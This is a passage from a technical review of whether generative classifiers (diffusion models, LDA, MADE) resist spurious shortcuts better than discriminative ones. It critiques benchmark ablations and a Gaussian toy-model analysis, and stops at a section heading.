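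On CelebA and Camelyon17, ERM scored above 92% in distribution, and networks that score that high can still differ greatly in the features they use. Retraining the last layer showed that the CelebA networks of Kirichenko and colleagues had learned hair color but gave it too little weight. On Camelyon17, networks with the same in-distribution accuracy ranged from useless to excellent at the new hospital. A training method that favors different features can therefore raise accuracy under the shift a great deal while barely changing it in distribution, which puts the method above the trend. For CelebA, this explanation assumes that the diffusion classifier's advantage does not come from its decision threshold.

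*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* provides some indirect support. Self-learning continues to train a network on unlabeled images from the test distribution, using the network's own predictions as labels. It improved accuracy on Camelyon17 but not on FMoW, which the paper attributes to FMoW's more diverse shifts. Self-learning needs initial predictions that are good enough to learn from, so its success on Camelyon17 suggests that the networks already had features that could work at the new hospital.

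Four datasets are too few to confirm this explanation, and the borrowed baselines make Living-17 and Entity-30 poor tests of it. One could test the explanation directly by training the ResNets on more FMoW images until they match the diffusion classifier's 62.8% in distribution. If the explanation is right, the ResNets should then score about as well as the diffusion classifier in the worst region.

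Another test would be to compare classifiers on chest X-rays from a new hospital. On the random split that Favero and colleagues used, a ResNet-50 scored 91.6% and their best diffusion classifier scored 86.1%, so higher in-distribution accuracy could not explain any gain by the diffusion classifier at the new hospital. Testing both there would show whether the diffusion classifier scores above the trend or is simply the weaker classifier.

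## Tests of what causes the difference

The diffusion classifiers and ResNets in these comparisons differ in training objective, architecture, size, image compression and decision threshold. Li and colleagues ran several experiments to find which of these differences matter, some on images and some on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups act as a shortcut for predicting toxicity. Their generative classifier for text is an autoregressive transformer that reads a token for the class and then predicts the comment one token at a time.

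### Gradients that do not fade

If the proposed mechanism is right, a discriminative network should stop learning from majority examples once the shortcut classifies them, and a generative one should keep learning. Li and colleagues checked this on CivilComments by measuring the gradient norm of each example,

‖∇_θ L(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖,

which is the length of the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the network's weights θ. They averaged the norms separately over majority examples and over one minority group, toxic comments about Black people. They then divided by the average majority norm at the fifth pass through the data. This makes the trends comparable between architectures but removes any difference in absolute size.

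In the discriminative model, the majority group's gradient soon fell almost to zero. The minority group's gradient started high and eventually decayed too. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradient norms throughout, and the norms rose slightly during training.

The discriminative curves show that the network fitted the minority comments in training, since the gradients from those comments could hardly have faded otherwise. Its poor worst-group accuracy therefore can't be explained by a failure to fit them. The network didn't learn enough from these comments to classify similar ones in the test set, much like the ResNets of Sagawa and colleagues, which classified almost every training image correctly.

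The generative curves are much weaker evidence. As Li and colleagues note, the gradient of a single example's likelihood does not go to zero, because some change to the weights would always make that one example more probable. Fitting a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ to a list of numbers shows why. The gradient of one number's loss with respect to μ is

(μ − xᵢ) / σ².

At the best fit, μ is the average of the numbers, so these per-example gradients add up to zero, but almost none of them is individually zero. They can even grow as the model improves. If μ is already correct and σ starts at twice its best value, each gradient is four times as large by the end of training.

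A generative classifier that relied entirely on the shortcut could therefore produce the same flat or rising curves. The class-conditional VAE that Yang and colleagues tested on CelebA presumably also had persistent gradients, yet it classified hair badly. The experiment's result is consistent with the proposed mechanism, but it would probably have been the same if the mechanism were wrong.

The norm also doesn't show what the model is learning. Much of the remaining signal may concern spelling, grammar and topic. Sudakov and colleagues found something similar in images when they measured how well each of an image's 256 tokens identified the class by itself. Accuracy peaked after the model had seen about 70 tokens. It then declined, probably because the model could predict later tokens from their neighbors regardless of the class, although these tokens still contribute to the loss.

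A more direct test would measure whether learning from a majority comment helps to classify a minority one. Let mⱼ be the log-likelihood of minority comment j under its correct class minus that under the other class. A small training step of size η on majority comment i changes it by about

Δmⱼ ≈ −η ∇_θ Lᵢ · ∇_θ mⱼ.

If this change stayed positive late in training for the generative model, the persistent gradient would be teaching it something useful about minority comments.

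### Adding p(x) to the discriminative objective

Generative pretraining often gives a network features that help in later classification, so the difference might come from modeling the input, whether or not the final classifier is generative. Li and colleagues tested this by moving the class token from the start of the sequence, where the generative classifier has it, to the end. The transformer then predicts the comment without knowing the class, which trains p(x), and then the class from the comment, which trains p(y | x). They also trained a model on p(y | x) alone. All three models had the same architecture and number of parameters.

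| Training objective | In distribution | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| p(y \| x) | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| p(x) and p(y \| x) | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| p(x \| y) | 79.8 | 61.4 |

Adding p(x) made practically no difference, so Li and colleagues reject the hypothesis. Since the architecture was the same, this is also their cleanest evidence that the form of the objective matters. The two generative forms are close relatives, because

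p(x) p(y | x) = p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y).

Exact models of either form would classify every comment identically, so the 26-point difference on the worst group must come from what the networks learned from limited data or how they used it to classify comments.

In this experiment, p(x) may still have improved the features without improving the decisions, because the last layer may have given useful features too little weight, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' CelebA network. Retraining the last layer of the first two models on group-balanced comments would test this.

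The generative model's in-distribution accuracy is a larger problem. It was 11.6 points lower than the discriminative model's and, if these are ordinary accuracies, lower than a classifier would get by labeling every comment harmless. That baseline appears to be about 88.6%, since two small models in *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) had exactly this accuracy and 0% on the worst group.

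As on CelebA, the decision threshold could explain the difference. If the model labels comments toxic too readily, false alarms lower its average accuracy, but its accuracy on toxic comments about minority groups rises. One way to check is to lower the discriminative model's threshold until its in-distribution accuracy also falls to 79.8%, then compare worst-group accuracy. Without this check, the 26-point difference could reflect what the model learned, its threshold, or both.

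The result also failed to replicate. Kasa and colleagues tested the same two placements of the class token on CivilComments, using models of about 30 million parameters. Worst-group accuracy was 52.9% with the class token at the end and 27.1% with it at the start.

### Model size

The generative classifier might do better because its diffusion model is about 15 times as large as a ResNet-50. However, larger ResNets did no better than smaller ones on Waterbirds, and Li and colleagues found the same on Camelyon17. On FMoW, ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-50, but ResNet-152 did no better than ResNet-101.

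Even ResNet-152 has only about 60 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as the diffusion model, so the claim that size is not responsible extrapolates from a flat trend. This is reasonable for Waterbirds, where a larger ResNet would have even more capacity to memorize 4,795 images, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger discriminative models did worse under a shift. CivilComments, a text dataset, provides a better control because their main discriminative model is larger than the generative one, with 67 million parameters compared with 42 million.

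Li and colleagues also varied the size of the generative models. Larger models were more accurate both in and out of distribution on FMoW and CivilComments. On Camelyon17, a small diffusion model did much better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large. Li and colleagues suspect that the larger model overfitted because training data were limited. However, Camelyon17 has about four times as many training images as FMoW, where the larger model helped. Those images may still be too limited, since they are patches from only three hospitals and resemble one another. The difference could also be due to chance, because accuracy at the new hospital varied a lot between identical ERM runs.

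Parameter counts also don't account for the computation used in each decision. The diffusion classifier averages over many noise samples, and averaging can raise accuracy considerably. In the any-order image model of Sudakov and colleagues, adding a second token order raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.6 points. A ResNet that averaged its predictions over many crops or noisy copies of each image would be a fairer comparison in this respect.

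### The pretrained image encoder

The autoencoder that compresses images for the diffusion model had been trained on images outside the benchmarks, an advantage that the ResNets did not have. Li and colleagues removed this advantage in a version that compresses images with PCA instead. They described each patch of 8 × 8 pixels by its first four principal components, the four patterns that account for most of the variation between patches, and rescaled the components to about equal variance. This gives as many numbers per image as the autoencoder does.

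| Dataset and test | Pretrained autoencoder | Principal components | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, in distribution | 96.8 | 93.8 | −3.0 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 79.4 | 61.7 | −17.7 |
| CelebA, in distribution | 91.2 | 91.3 | +0.1 |
| CelebA, worst group | 69.4 | 71.1 | +1.7 |
| Camelyon17, in distribution | 98.3 | 98.7 | +0.4 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 90.8 | 93.8 | +3.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the pretrained encoder has no consistent effect, because the simpler encoding did better on two of the three datasets. But counting datasets gives too much weight to two small gains. The gain on CelebA amounts to three photographs if the worst group is blond men, and the gain on Camelyon17 is less than half the standard deviation between ERM runs at that hospital. The drop on Waterbirds is about seven times its sampling error. It is the only large change under a shift,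 and it is in the direction expected if the objection is right.

Without the pretrained encoder, the diffusion classifier's lead over ERM on the worst Waterbirds group shrinks from 47.2 to 29.5 points. The encoder therefore accounts for more than a third of the lead, but not all of it.

The drop may come from the compression rather than the lack of outside training data. The compression reduces the 192 numbers in each patch to four components, which probably keep brightness, color and coarse edges but lose the fine detail that distinguishes a gull's bill from a crow's. An autoencoder trained only on Waterbirds might preserve more of that detail. The compression also affects the decision because the classifier sums squared errors over the compressed image, so a different encoding changes how much each visual property counts, even if the generative model is equally good.

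Giving the ResNets the autoencoder's compressed images as input would help to separate these effects. If the ResNets' worst-group accuracy rose substantially, that would suggest the encoder helps both kinds of classifier, and a fair comparison on Waterbirds would use it for both.

### Generated images as a check on shortcuts

A generative classifier can produce images of each class, which researchers can inspect to see what it associates with the label. This works only if the images reflect how the model classifies, but on CelebA, accuracy followed validation loss rather than image quality.

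Li and colleagues give a mathematical reason why quality and accuracy can come apart. Take any generative classifier p(x | y) and mix it with an unrelated distribution that is the same for every class:

p̃(x | y) = λ p(x | y) + (1 − λ) p_other(x).

Subtracting the new model's likelihood for one class from its likelihood for another cancels the p_other term and leaves λ times the original difference. If the classes are equally common, every decision therefore stays the same for any positive λ. If λ is 0.01 and p_other produces random noise, 99 of 100 generated images are noise, but the classifier is as accurate as before.

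The images can still reveal associations. Late in training, the CelebA model generated a man for "blond", and Li and colleagues infer that the model had weakened its link between hair color and gender. The sample is small, and it is unclear how much the link should weaken. An exact model of CelebA would generate some blond men but would still count a male face as evidence against "blond". An early checkpoint may have exaggerated the correlation, and later training may have reduced it to its true strength. That would be an improvement, but the model would still rely on gender as much as the training data justify.

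A more direct test would measure where the evidence for a decision comes from. Sudakov and colleagues did this for ImageNet by comparing each token's log-likelihood under the correct class and under a randomly chosen wrong one. They use the resulting maps as evidence that averaging over token orders makes the classifier use more of an object's shape.

The same approach would suit Waterbirds, which comes with an outline of every bird. For each location in the image, one could subtract the diffusion model's prediction error under one class from its error under the other, then add up the differences separately inside and outside the outline. The outside total would approximate how much of the evidence comes from the background. The background could also affect the differences inside the outline, because the network predicts each location from the whole image. Swapping the background behind the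 same bird would show how large this effect is.

### Architecture, cropping and noise

Li and colleagues compared the two objectives within one architecture on text, but not on images. Their image diffusion model is a U-Net, which shrinks an image in stages and then expands it again. A discriminative classifier could use the same U-Net on the same compressed images, with a final classification layer and a cross-entropy loss. Comparing the two would control for architecture, size and the pretrained encoder.

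In the closest available comparison, by Sudakov and colleagues on ImageNet, the large DiT did worse than the large ViT throughout. Both are transformers of similar size with the same number of tokens per image, so diffusion showed no sign of an advantage when the architectures were similar. However, ImageNet has more than 250 times as many training images as Waterbirds, and the advantage may be specific to small training sets.

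Their results also varied widely among generative models. SiT is a transformer much like DiT, but it is trained with flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. At the extra-large size, SiT scored 7.5 points lower than DiT on ImageNet and 14.5 points lower on ImageNet-R. Evidently, modeling p(x | y) does not by itself determine how robust a classifier will be, even with similar networks and the same training images.

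The tests also did not examine differences in data augmentation. Random crops may have hurt the ResNets on Waterbirds as well as on Camelyon17, because a crop can cut off most of the bird. The labeled image then shows little but water or forest, so training rewards the network for using the background. Training the ResNets on whole images would show how much cropping contributes to their low worst-group accuracy.

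Diffusion training also acts as unusually strong data augmentation, since the network sees every image at many noise levels. Jaini and colleagues tested whether this alone could explain why generative classifiers rely more on shape than on texture. They measured shape bias on images whose shape and texture indicate different classes. Shape bias is the share of decisions that match the shape, among all decisions that match either the shape or the texture. They then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with diffusion-style noise added to the images and measured its accuracy on 17 sets of distorted or stylized images.

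| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21% | 56% |
| Noise in training | 57% | 57% |
| Noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% |

Noise produced most of the shape bias without a generative objective. Jaini and colleagues suggest that noise hides fine textures and forces the network to rely on larger structures. But accuracy under the shifts barely changed when they added noise in training, and fell by 13 points when they also added it in testing. This counts against the suggestion by Chen and colleagues that training on noisy images explains the robustness of diffusion classifiers, at least for a ResNet-50 on these images.

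Noise is not necessary for a strong shape bias. Parti, an autoregressive text-to-image model that does not train by removing noise, had a shape bias of 92%. But it learned from far more varied data than ImageNet, so its training objective may not be the reason for its shape bias.

The shortcuts on Waterbirds and CelebA are scenery and gender, which remain recognizable under moderate noise, so noise augmentation seems unlikely to close the 47-point gap on Waterbirds. It could matter more on Camelyon17, where small differences in stain and texture can mislead a network. Retraining the ResNets with noise would test this and would take little compute.

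## Gaussian data: two analyses with opposite results

On photographs and comments, changing the training objective usually also changes the architecture, the augmentation or the decision threshold. Synthetic data allow a cleaner comparison because the experimenter sets how reliable each feature is and can calculate what an exact model would do. Li and colleagues designed a synthetic task on which a simple generative classifier almost ignored the shortcut. Kasa and colleagues compared small neural networks on a similar task and found that the generative classifiers relied on the shortcut more than the discriminative ones did.

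### The data

Li and colleagues' task has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example is a list of d numbers:

- a core feature, which follows a Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation σ;
- a shortcut, which equals yB with probability 0.9 and −yB otherwise;
- d − 2 noise features, which follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_noise in both classes.

The minority groups are the 10% of examples in which the shortcut has the wrong sign. A smaller σ makes the core feature more reliable. At σ = 0.15, the midpoint between the classes lies 6.7 standard deviations from each class mean, so the core feature alone classifies practically every example correctly. B changes the size of the shortcut but not its reliability. The noise features carry no information about the class, but a classifier can use them to memorize training examples.

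The recipe combines two earlier ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, used Gaussian core and spurious features, with 100 dimensions of each and 3,000 training examples. They gave the minority groups extra weight in training and varied the size of the model. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit every training example, while the largest models leveled off at about 55%. When they replaced the spurious features with noise, large models no longer did worse than small ones. They suggest that a large model favors the solution that requires the least memorization, and a model that relies on the spurious features has to memorize only the minority examples.

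The two-valued shortcut comes from Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They wanted to know why classifiers use a shortcut even when the core feature is always right and easy to learn, so they kept the rest of the task as simple as possible.

### How the two classifiers set their weights

Li and colleagues' generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It fits a Gaussian to each class, with separate means μ₊ and μ₋ but a shared covariance matrix Σ. Because the covariance is shared, the quadratic terms cancel when one log-likelihood is subtracted from the other. The result is a linear rule with weights

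w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

The features in this task are independent within each class, so Σ is diagonal with plenty of data. LDA then weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. The core feature's weight is 2/σ², which is 89 at σ = 0.15 and 5.6 at σ = 0.6. LDA thus gives a large weight to a feature that varies little within a class.

The discriminative classifier is logistic regression without regularization. If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, the data are separable, and the loss has no minimum at any finite weights because scaling those weights up always lowers it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed why gradient descent then approaches the widest possible margin, the tendency that Puli and colleagues blame for shortcut learning. Once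 the weights classify every example correctly, the loss on each one falls roughly as e^(−m), where m = y(w · x) is its margin. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient, so further training mainly raises those margins. The direction of w converges to that of the maximum-margin solution, the shortest w that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

Convergence is slow. The distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Soudry and colleagues stress that the result is specific to gradient descent and that adaptive optimizers such as Adam behave differently.

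A maximum-margin classifier does not always use the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues consider the case where the core feature equals y and there is no noise. The data consist of only four points, two per class, and the widest margin comes from the core feature alone. This is no longer true when there are many noise features and few examples.

Suppose there are 32 training examples, three of them from minority groups, with B = 1, σ = 0.15 and 1,024 noise features with standard deviation 0.6. The noise in each example forms a vector of length about 19, nearly perpendicular to all the others. The classifier can memorize an example by using that example's noise to raise its margin by a, which adds only a²/369 to the squared length of w. The shortest solution therefore puts a weight of about 0.076 on the core feature and 0.060 on the shortcut, and most of every margin comes from the noise.

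The noise in new examples is different, so it adds only random error, with a standard deviation of about 0.155. In the majority groups, the core feature and the shortcut add up to 0.136, which gives an accuracy of about 81%. In the minority groups, they nearly cancel, leaving 0.016 and an accuracy of about 54%.

### Results with a reliable and an unreliable core feature

Li and colleagues ran the comparison with d = 1,026 and σ_noise = 0.6, and varied the number of training examples. At σ = 0.15, LDA and logistic regression had similar in-distribution accuracy, but LDA was much more accurate on the minority groups, with practically no gap between majority and minority. LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut with as few as 16 training examples. Logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples, and it also put more weight on the noise than LDA did.

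At σ = 0.6, the result reversed, and LDA did worse than logistic regression both in distribution and on the minority groups. Li and colleagues infer that generative classifiers rely more on consistently predictive features, and give the core feature less weight when it becomes less consistent. The formula 2/σ² supports this, since the core weight falls by a factor of 16 between the two settings. But the formula assumes that Σ is invertible, which it is not with 16 or 32 examples.

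### LDA with fewer examples than dimensions

The covariance matrix estimated from 32 examples, after subtracting two class means, has rank at most 30, while the data have 1,026 dimensions. A full covariance matrix of that size has 526,851 separate entries. The abstract of *Fast Classification Rates for High-Dimensional Gaussian Generative Models* notes that LDA "has been shown to behave poorly in high-dimensional settings". Ng and Jordan found a sample-size advantage for naive Bayes, which, unlike LDA, estimates no covariances, and *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* extended that result to more than two classes. So it is surprising that LDA did so well with 16 examples.

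The explanation probably lies in how the software replaces the missing inverse, which Li and colleagues do not specify. A common choice would be the Python library scikit-learn. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *LinearDiscriminantAnalysis*, the default solver never computes the covariance matrix and is recommended for data with many features. The source code, in Debian's *discriminant analysis* file, works as follows:

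1. Subtract the class mean from each example and compute the standard deviation of every feature within the classes.
2. Divide each feature by its standard deviation.
3. Find the directions in which the rescaled training examples vary, discard all others, and invert the covariance along the directions that remain.

Step 2 makes no difference when there are more examples than dimensions, because the rescaling cancels out of the final rule, but it matters a great deal when there are fewer. At σ = 0.15, rescaling stretches the core feature so that its class means are 13.3 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.7 for the shortcut. Without step 2, step 3 mostly discards the core feature, because it keeps the directions in which the training examples vary and this feature varies very little.

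The table gives rough large-d approximations for the example above, with 32 training examples and B = 1. They are not results from either paper.

| Classifier | σ = 0.15, majority | σ = 0.15, minority | σ = 0.6, majority | σ = 0.6, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81 | 54 | 80 | 53 |
| LDA with rescaling | 81 | 79 | 56 | 51 |
| LDA without rescaling | 53 | 48 | 56 | 51 |

LDA with rescaling reproduces what Li and colleagues found at both values of σ, including the small gap between groups at σ = 0.15 and the loss on both measures at σ = 0.6. LDA without rescaling would have accuracy close to chance at both. So Li and colleagues probably used scikit-learn's default or another method that rescales each feature.

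Li and colleagues chose LDA over naive Bayes because rotating the data doesn't change LDA's predictions, whereas it can change those of naive Bayes. LDA loses this property when examples are scarce and each coordinate is rescaled separately. A random rotation of the data, which spreads the core feature over all 1,026 coordinates, would test this. Logistic regression would perform exactly as well as before. LDA's performance should fall to roughly the level in the last row of the table, because every rotated coordinate has about the same standard deviation and rescaling no longer distinguishes the core feature.

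A second test would give logistic regression the rescaled features. By the same approximation, it would score close to 100% on both groups at σ = 0.15, well above LDA. The protection against the shortcut seems to come from using how much each feature varies within a class, and the rest of the LDA procedure lowers accuracy at this sample size. Within-class variation is information about p(x | y), so this partly supports Li and colleagues' explanation. But a discriminative classifier can use the same information in a preprocessing step. The information also helps here only because the core feature is a single coordinate, unlike a bird in a photograph.

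Xue and Titterington (2008) had already warned against drawing conclusions about all generative and discriminative classifiers from comparisons of logistic regression with naive Bayes or diagonal-covariance LDA. With few examples, rescaled LDA has much in common with both naive Bayes and diagonal-covariance LDA.

### The phase diagrams

Li and colleagues then mapped when each classifier does better, using 32 training examples and 1,024 dimensions. Each diagram has the shortcut size B on one axis and the noise variance on the other, and σ varies between diagrams. The color of each point shows which classifier does better in distribution and which does better out of distribution. Li and colleagues call the regions of a single color "phases".

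| Phase | Better in distribution | Better on minority groups | Where it occurs | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generative | Generative | High noise variance | Waterbirds, FMoW |
| 2 | Discriminative | Discriminative | Low noise variance | None |
| 3 | Discriminative | Generative | Moderate noise, strong shortcut | CelebA, CivilComments |
| 4 | Generative | Discriminative | Very rare | None |

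Li and colleagues place Camelyon17 on the border between phases 1 and 3. As σ rises, LDA relies more on the shortcut and the noise. They say that neither approach is uniformly better. But they add that B and the noise variance have no upper limit, and that the generative classifier should benefit as either increases.

In phase 3, the noise is moderate. Logistic regression memorizes some examples, but not enough to ruin its in-distribution accuracy, and a strong shortcut makes up for what it has failed to learn about the core feature. Relying on the shortcut also lowers its accuracy on the minority groups. With more noise, it overfits so much that its in-distribution accuracy suffers even with the shortcut, which gives phase 1.

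If Li and colleagues did rescale each feature, however, neither axis of the diagrams affects LDA. Multiplying the shortcut or the noise by 10 also multiplies its standard deviation by 10, and step 2 removes the difference. LDA's accuracy would then be constant across each diagram, and logistic regression would exceed it in some places and fall short of it in others. The boundaries between phases would show when maximum-margin training fails, but give little information about when generative modeling succeeds. Only σ, which changes from one diagram to the next, would affect both classifiers.

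The placement of the benchmarks also explains less than it seems to, because it restates the benchmark results in the toy model's terms. Nobody has measured B or the noise variance of Waterbirds, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these quantities are hard to map onto real images or text. They assigned each benchmark to a phase according to which classifier scored higher. The generative classifier scored higher under the shift on all five, so only phases 1 and 3 were possible (apart from the very rare ties), and in-distribution accuracy decided between them.

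To really test the toy model, one would have to predict a change of phase before observing it. For example, one could shrink the CelebA training set in steps. Less data means more overfitting, so if the toy model is right, the discriminative classifier should lose its in-distribution lead and CelebA should move from phase 3 to phase 1. Adding bird photographs to Waterbirds should have the opposite effect.

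### With unlimited data, LDA overcounts the shortcut

Small samples account for much of the behavior described so far. Neither paper derives what happens when both classifiers have unlimited data, but the derivation takes only a few lines.

An exact model of either kind should add ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or 2.20, to the log-odds of the class that the shortcut indicates. Logistic regression can represent this exactly, because the correct log-odds are linear in the features:

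log-odds = (2/σ²) x_core + (2.20/B) x_spu.

At σ = 0.6, the classes overlap, so a large dataset is not separable. Logistic regression then has a finite best solution, which approaches these weights as the data grow.

LDA fits a Gaussian to the shortcut within each class, although the shortcut takes only the values B and −B. In class +1, the shortcut has mean 0.9B − 0.1B = 0.8B and variance B² − (0.8B)² = 0.36B². LDA's weight on the shortcut is therefore 1.6B / 0.36B² = 4.44/B, and a shortcut value of B adds 4.44 to the log-odds, about twice the correct amount. The weight is too large because −B lies three standard deviations below the mean of class +1, so the fitted Gaussian treats it as very rare, although it occurs in one out of ten examples in that class.

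On a minority example, the shortcut's evidence counts against the correct class. The core feature's evidence has mean 2/σ² and standard deviation 2/σ, so if the shortcut contributes L, minority accuracy is

Φ(1/σ − Lσ/2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Setting L to 4.44 gives the result for LDA, 2.20 that of the exact classifier, and 0 that of a classifier that uses the core feature alone.

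| σ | LDA | Exact classifier | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.30 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 0.60 | 63.1 | 84.3 | 95.2 |
| 1.00 | 11.1 | 46.1 | 84.1 |

At σ = 0.15, overcounting does no harm, because the core feature supplies evidence of about 89 on average. All three classifiers are practically perfect, so the large gap that Li and colleagues found at this setting must come from small samples. The gap shows how the two methods behave when data are scarce, but it is not evidence of a lasting difference between them.

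At σ = 0.6, LDA is 21 points less accurate than the exact classifier on the minority groups. It is also less accurate in distribution, at 96.2% compared with 97.5%. Both gaps come from LDA's wrong assumption about the shape of the shortcut's distribution. A generative classifier that modeled the shortcut as a feature with two values would match the exact classifier. On the minority groups, even the exact classifier is 11 points less accurate than a classifier that uses only the core feature, because it relies on the shortcut as much as the training distribution justifies.

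The error grows sharply as the shortcut becomes more correlated with the label. If the two agreed 60% of the time, LDA would add 0.42 to the log-odds instead of the correct 0.41. At 95% agreement, the rate in Waterbirds, it would add 9.5 instead of 2.9, and at 99% it would add 49 instead of 4.6.

### The reply with neural networks

Kasa and colleagues object to the choice of classifiers. LDA has a closed-form solution, which they say gives it an inherent advantage when the data match its Gaussian assumptions. Logistic regression learns iteratively and can end up with a poor boundary when there are many dimensions and few examples. The comparison would then mix the effect of the objective with that of the estimation procedure.

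They are right that the procedures matter, but not quite for the reasons they give. The two-valued shortcut violates LDA's assumptions, which hurts LDA at σ = 0.6. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so it does not get stuck either. It uses the shortcut because, on separable data, its weights approach the direction of the maximum-margin solution, which uses the shortcut too. However, LDA's success with 16 examples does seem to depend on a step in the estimation procedure that rescales each feature.

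To avoid the problem, Kasa and colleagues trained both classifiers by gradient descent. The discriminative one is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 128 units and 17,410 parameters in all. The generative one is a MADE (masked autoencoder for distribution estimation) with the same hidden layers and 18,440 parameters. It predicts the features one after another,

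p(x | y) = p(x₁ | y) · p(x₂ | x₁, y) · … · p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1}, y),

where masks in the network ensure that each prediction uses only the class and the earlier features. Each factor is a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation the network outputs. Bayes' rule then gives the class.

Kasa and colleagues' data differ from Li and colleagues' in two ways. The shortcut still agrees with the label in 90% of examples, but its value is drawn from a Gaussian centered on +μ_spu or −μ_spu instead of being one of two fixed values. There are also far fewer noise features, with two in the main configuration and 64 at most. Kasa and colleagues also varied the distance of the core feature's mean from zero between 0.25 and 1.25, along with the depth and width of the networks, and repeated the runs with five random seeds. Both networks trained with Adam for up to 1,000 epochs and stopped when validation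 accuracy had not improved for 50 epochs.

The MLP had higher overall and worst-group accuracy than MADE at every training-set size, and more data did not fully remove MADE's reliance on the shortcut. The MLP learned a nearly straight boundary that followed the core feature, while MADE learned a curved one that leaned toward the majority groups. As the number of noise features grew, MADE's accuracy fell to near chance, while the MLP's dropped little. Making the core feature more reliable helped the MLP but had almost no effect on MADE.

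With 64 noise features, MADE has 42,372 parameters and the MLP has 25,346, so MADE does not fail for lack of parameters. Kasa and colleagues attribute the failure to its objective. A generative classifier has to model every feature, including the irrelevant ones, and it assigns low probability to examples that depart from the majority pattern.

A repeat of the experiment used two small transformers that share a backbone and treat each feature as a token. The discriminative transformer can attend to all features at once and averages the results before classifying. The generative one processes the features in order and predicts a Gaussian for each. The discriminative transformer again had consistently higher worst-group accuracy, so the result is not specific to MADE.

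### Whether the two studies can be reconciled

Differences in the conditions explain some of the disagreement. In Li and colleagues' experiments, LDA loses when the core feature is unreliable, meaning that its mean is only a few standard deviations from zero. The distance is 6.7 standard deviations in the setting where LDA won and 1.7 in the one where it lost. If the standard deviation in Kasa and colleagues' data is 1, their distances run from 0.25 to 1.25, all below the value at which LDA lost. Logistic regression also has little opportunity to memorize when there are only two noise features, and in the phase diagrams low noise favors the discriminative classifier on both measures. Both studies' results would therefore lead us to expect the MLP to win in Kasa and colleagues' main configuration.

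The assumption of a single Gaussian applies to their generative networks as well. Within a class, the shortcut in their data has two peaks, a large one at the usual value and a small one at the opposite value. MADE can adjust the Gaussian for each feature according to the features that came before, but this doesn't help, because the other features say nothing about which peak an example belongs to once the class is known. The generative transformer has the same limitation. At x_spu = μ_spu, the best Gaussian fit adds

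1.6 μ_spu² / (σ_spu² + 0.36 μ_spu²)

to the log-odds. If the peaks are narrow, with σ_spu a quarter of μ_spu, this comes to 3.8, when the correct amount is 2.2. If they are as wide as μ_spu, it is 1.2, slightly less than the correct 1.4. But the Gaussian model's evidence keeps growing for more extreme values of the shortcut, while the correct evidence never exceeds 2.2. More data cannot fix this, which fits the finding that MADE's reliance on the shortcut persisted as the training set grew.

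However, the wrong assumption does not explain the other two findings. A well-fitted Gaussian model should improve quickly as the core feature becomes more reliable. In the large-sample table, LDA makes the same wrong assumption about the shortcut, yet its minority accuracy rises from 11% to 63% and then to almost 100%. MADE barely changed as the core feature became more reliable.

The collapse under noise is also too severe. The noise features are Gaussian with the same distribution in both classes, so MADE's assumptions about them are correct, and they should reduce accuracy only through estimation error. Suppose the core feature has mean ±0.75 and standard deviation 1, and a Gaussian model estimates the class means of 64 noise features from 1,000 examples. The errors in those means add a random term with a standard deviation of about 0.5 to the log-odds. Without the shortcut, this would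 lower accuracy from about 77% to 76%, which is still far above chance.

These two findings suggest that MADE fitted the data badly. It could represent LDA's solution, since any multivariate Gaussian can be written as a sequence of linear predictions of this kind, but training may not have found anything as good. One possible cause is overfitting, because a network with tens of thousands of parameters can learn nonexistent dependencies among noise features. Another is that both networks stopped according to validation accuracy, which suits the MLP's objective better than MADE's. The MLP's loss targets accuracy almost directly, but with 66 features, the core feature accounts for only a small part of MADE's loss, so accuracy could stall for 50 epochs while the likelihood was still improving.

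Early stopping probably helped the discriminative classifier as well. Li and colleagues studied the maximum-margin solution that gradient descent approaches after very long training. An MLP trained with Adam and stopped early may not get close to such a solution, and it may stop before it has memorized the minority examples. So Li and colleagues compared a favorable version of the generative classifier with an unfavorable version of the discriminative one, and Kasa and colleagues may have done the reverse.

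Fitting LDA to Kasa and colleagues' data would show which explanation is right. If LDA had a higher likelihood on held-out examples than MADE, then MADE was poorly trained and its results are weak evidence about generative objectives. If MADE had the higher likelihood and still did worse on the minority groups, the objection to generative classifiers would be much stronger. A third model, a MADE that outputs a mixture of two Gaussians for each feature, would remove the wrong assumption about the shortcut, and any remaining gap to the MLP would have to come from estimation or optimization.

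The single-Gaussian error should matter less for the classifiers in the benchmark studies, because a diffusion model can represent a feature with two peaks and a language model predicts a separate probability for every possible token. The poor worst-group accuracy that Kasa and colleagues found with generative text classifiers therefore needs a separate explanation.

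## 2025 and 2026: text classifiers and the contrary result

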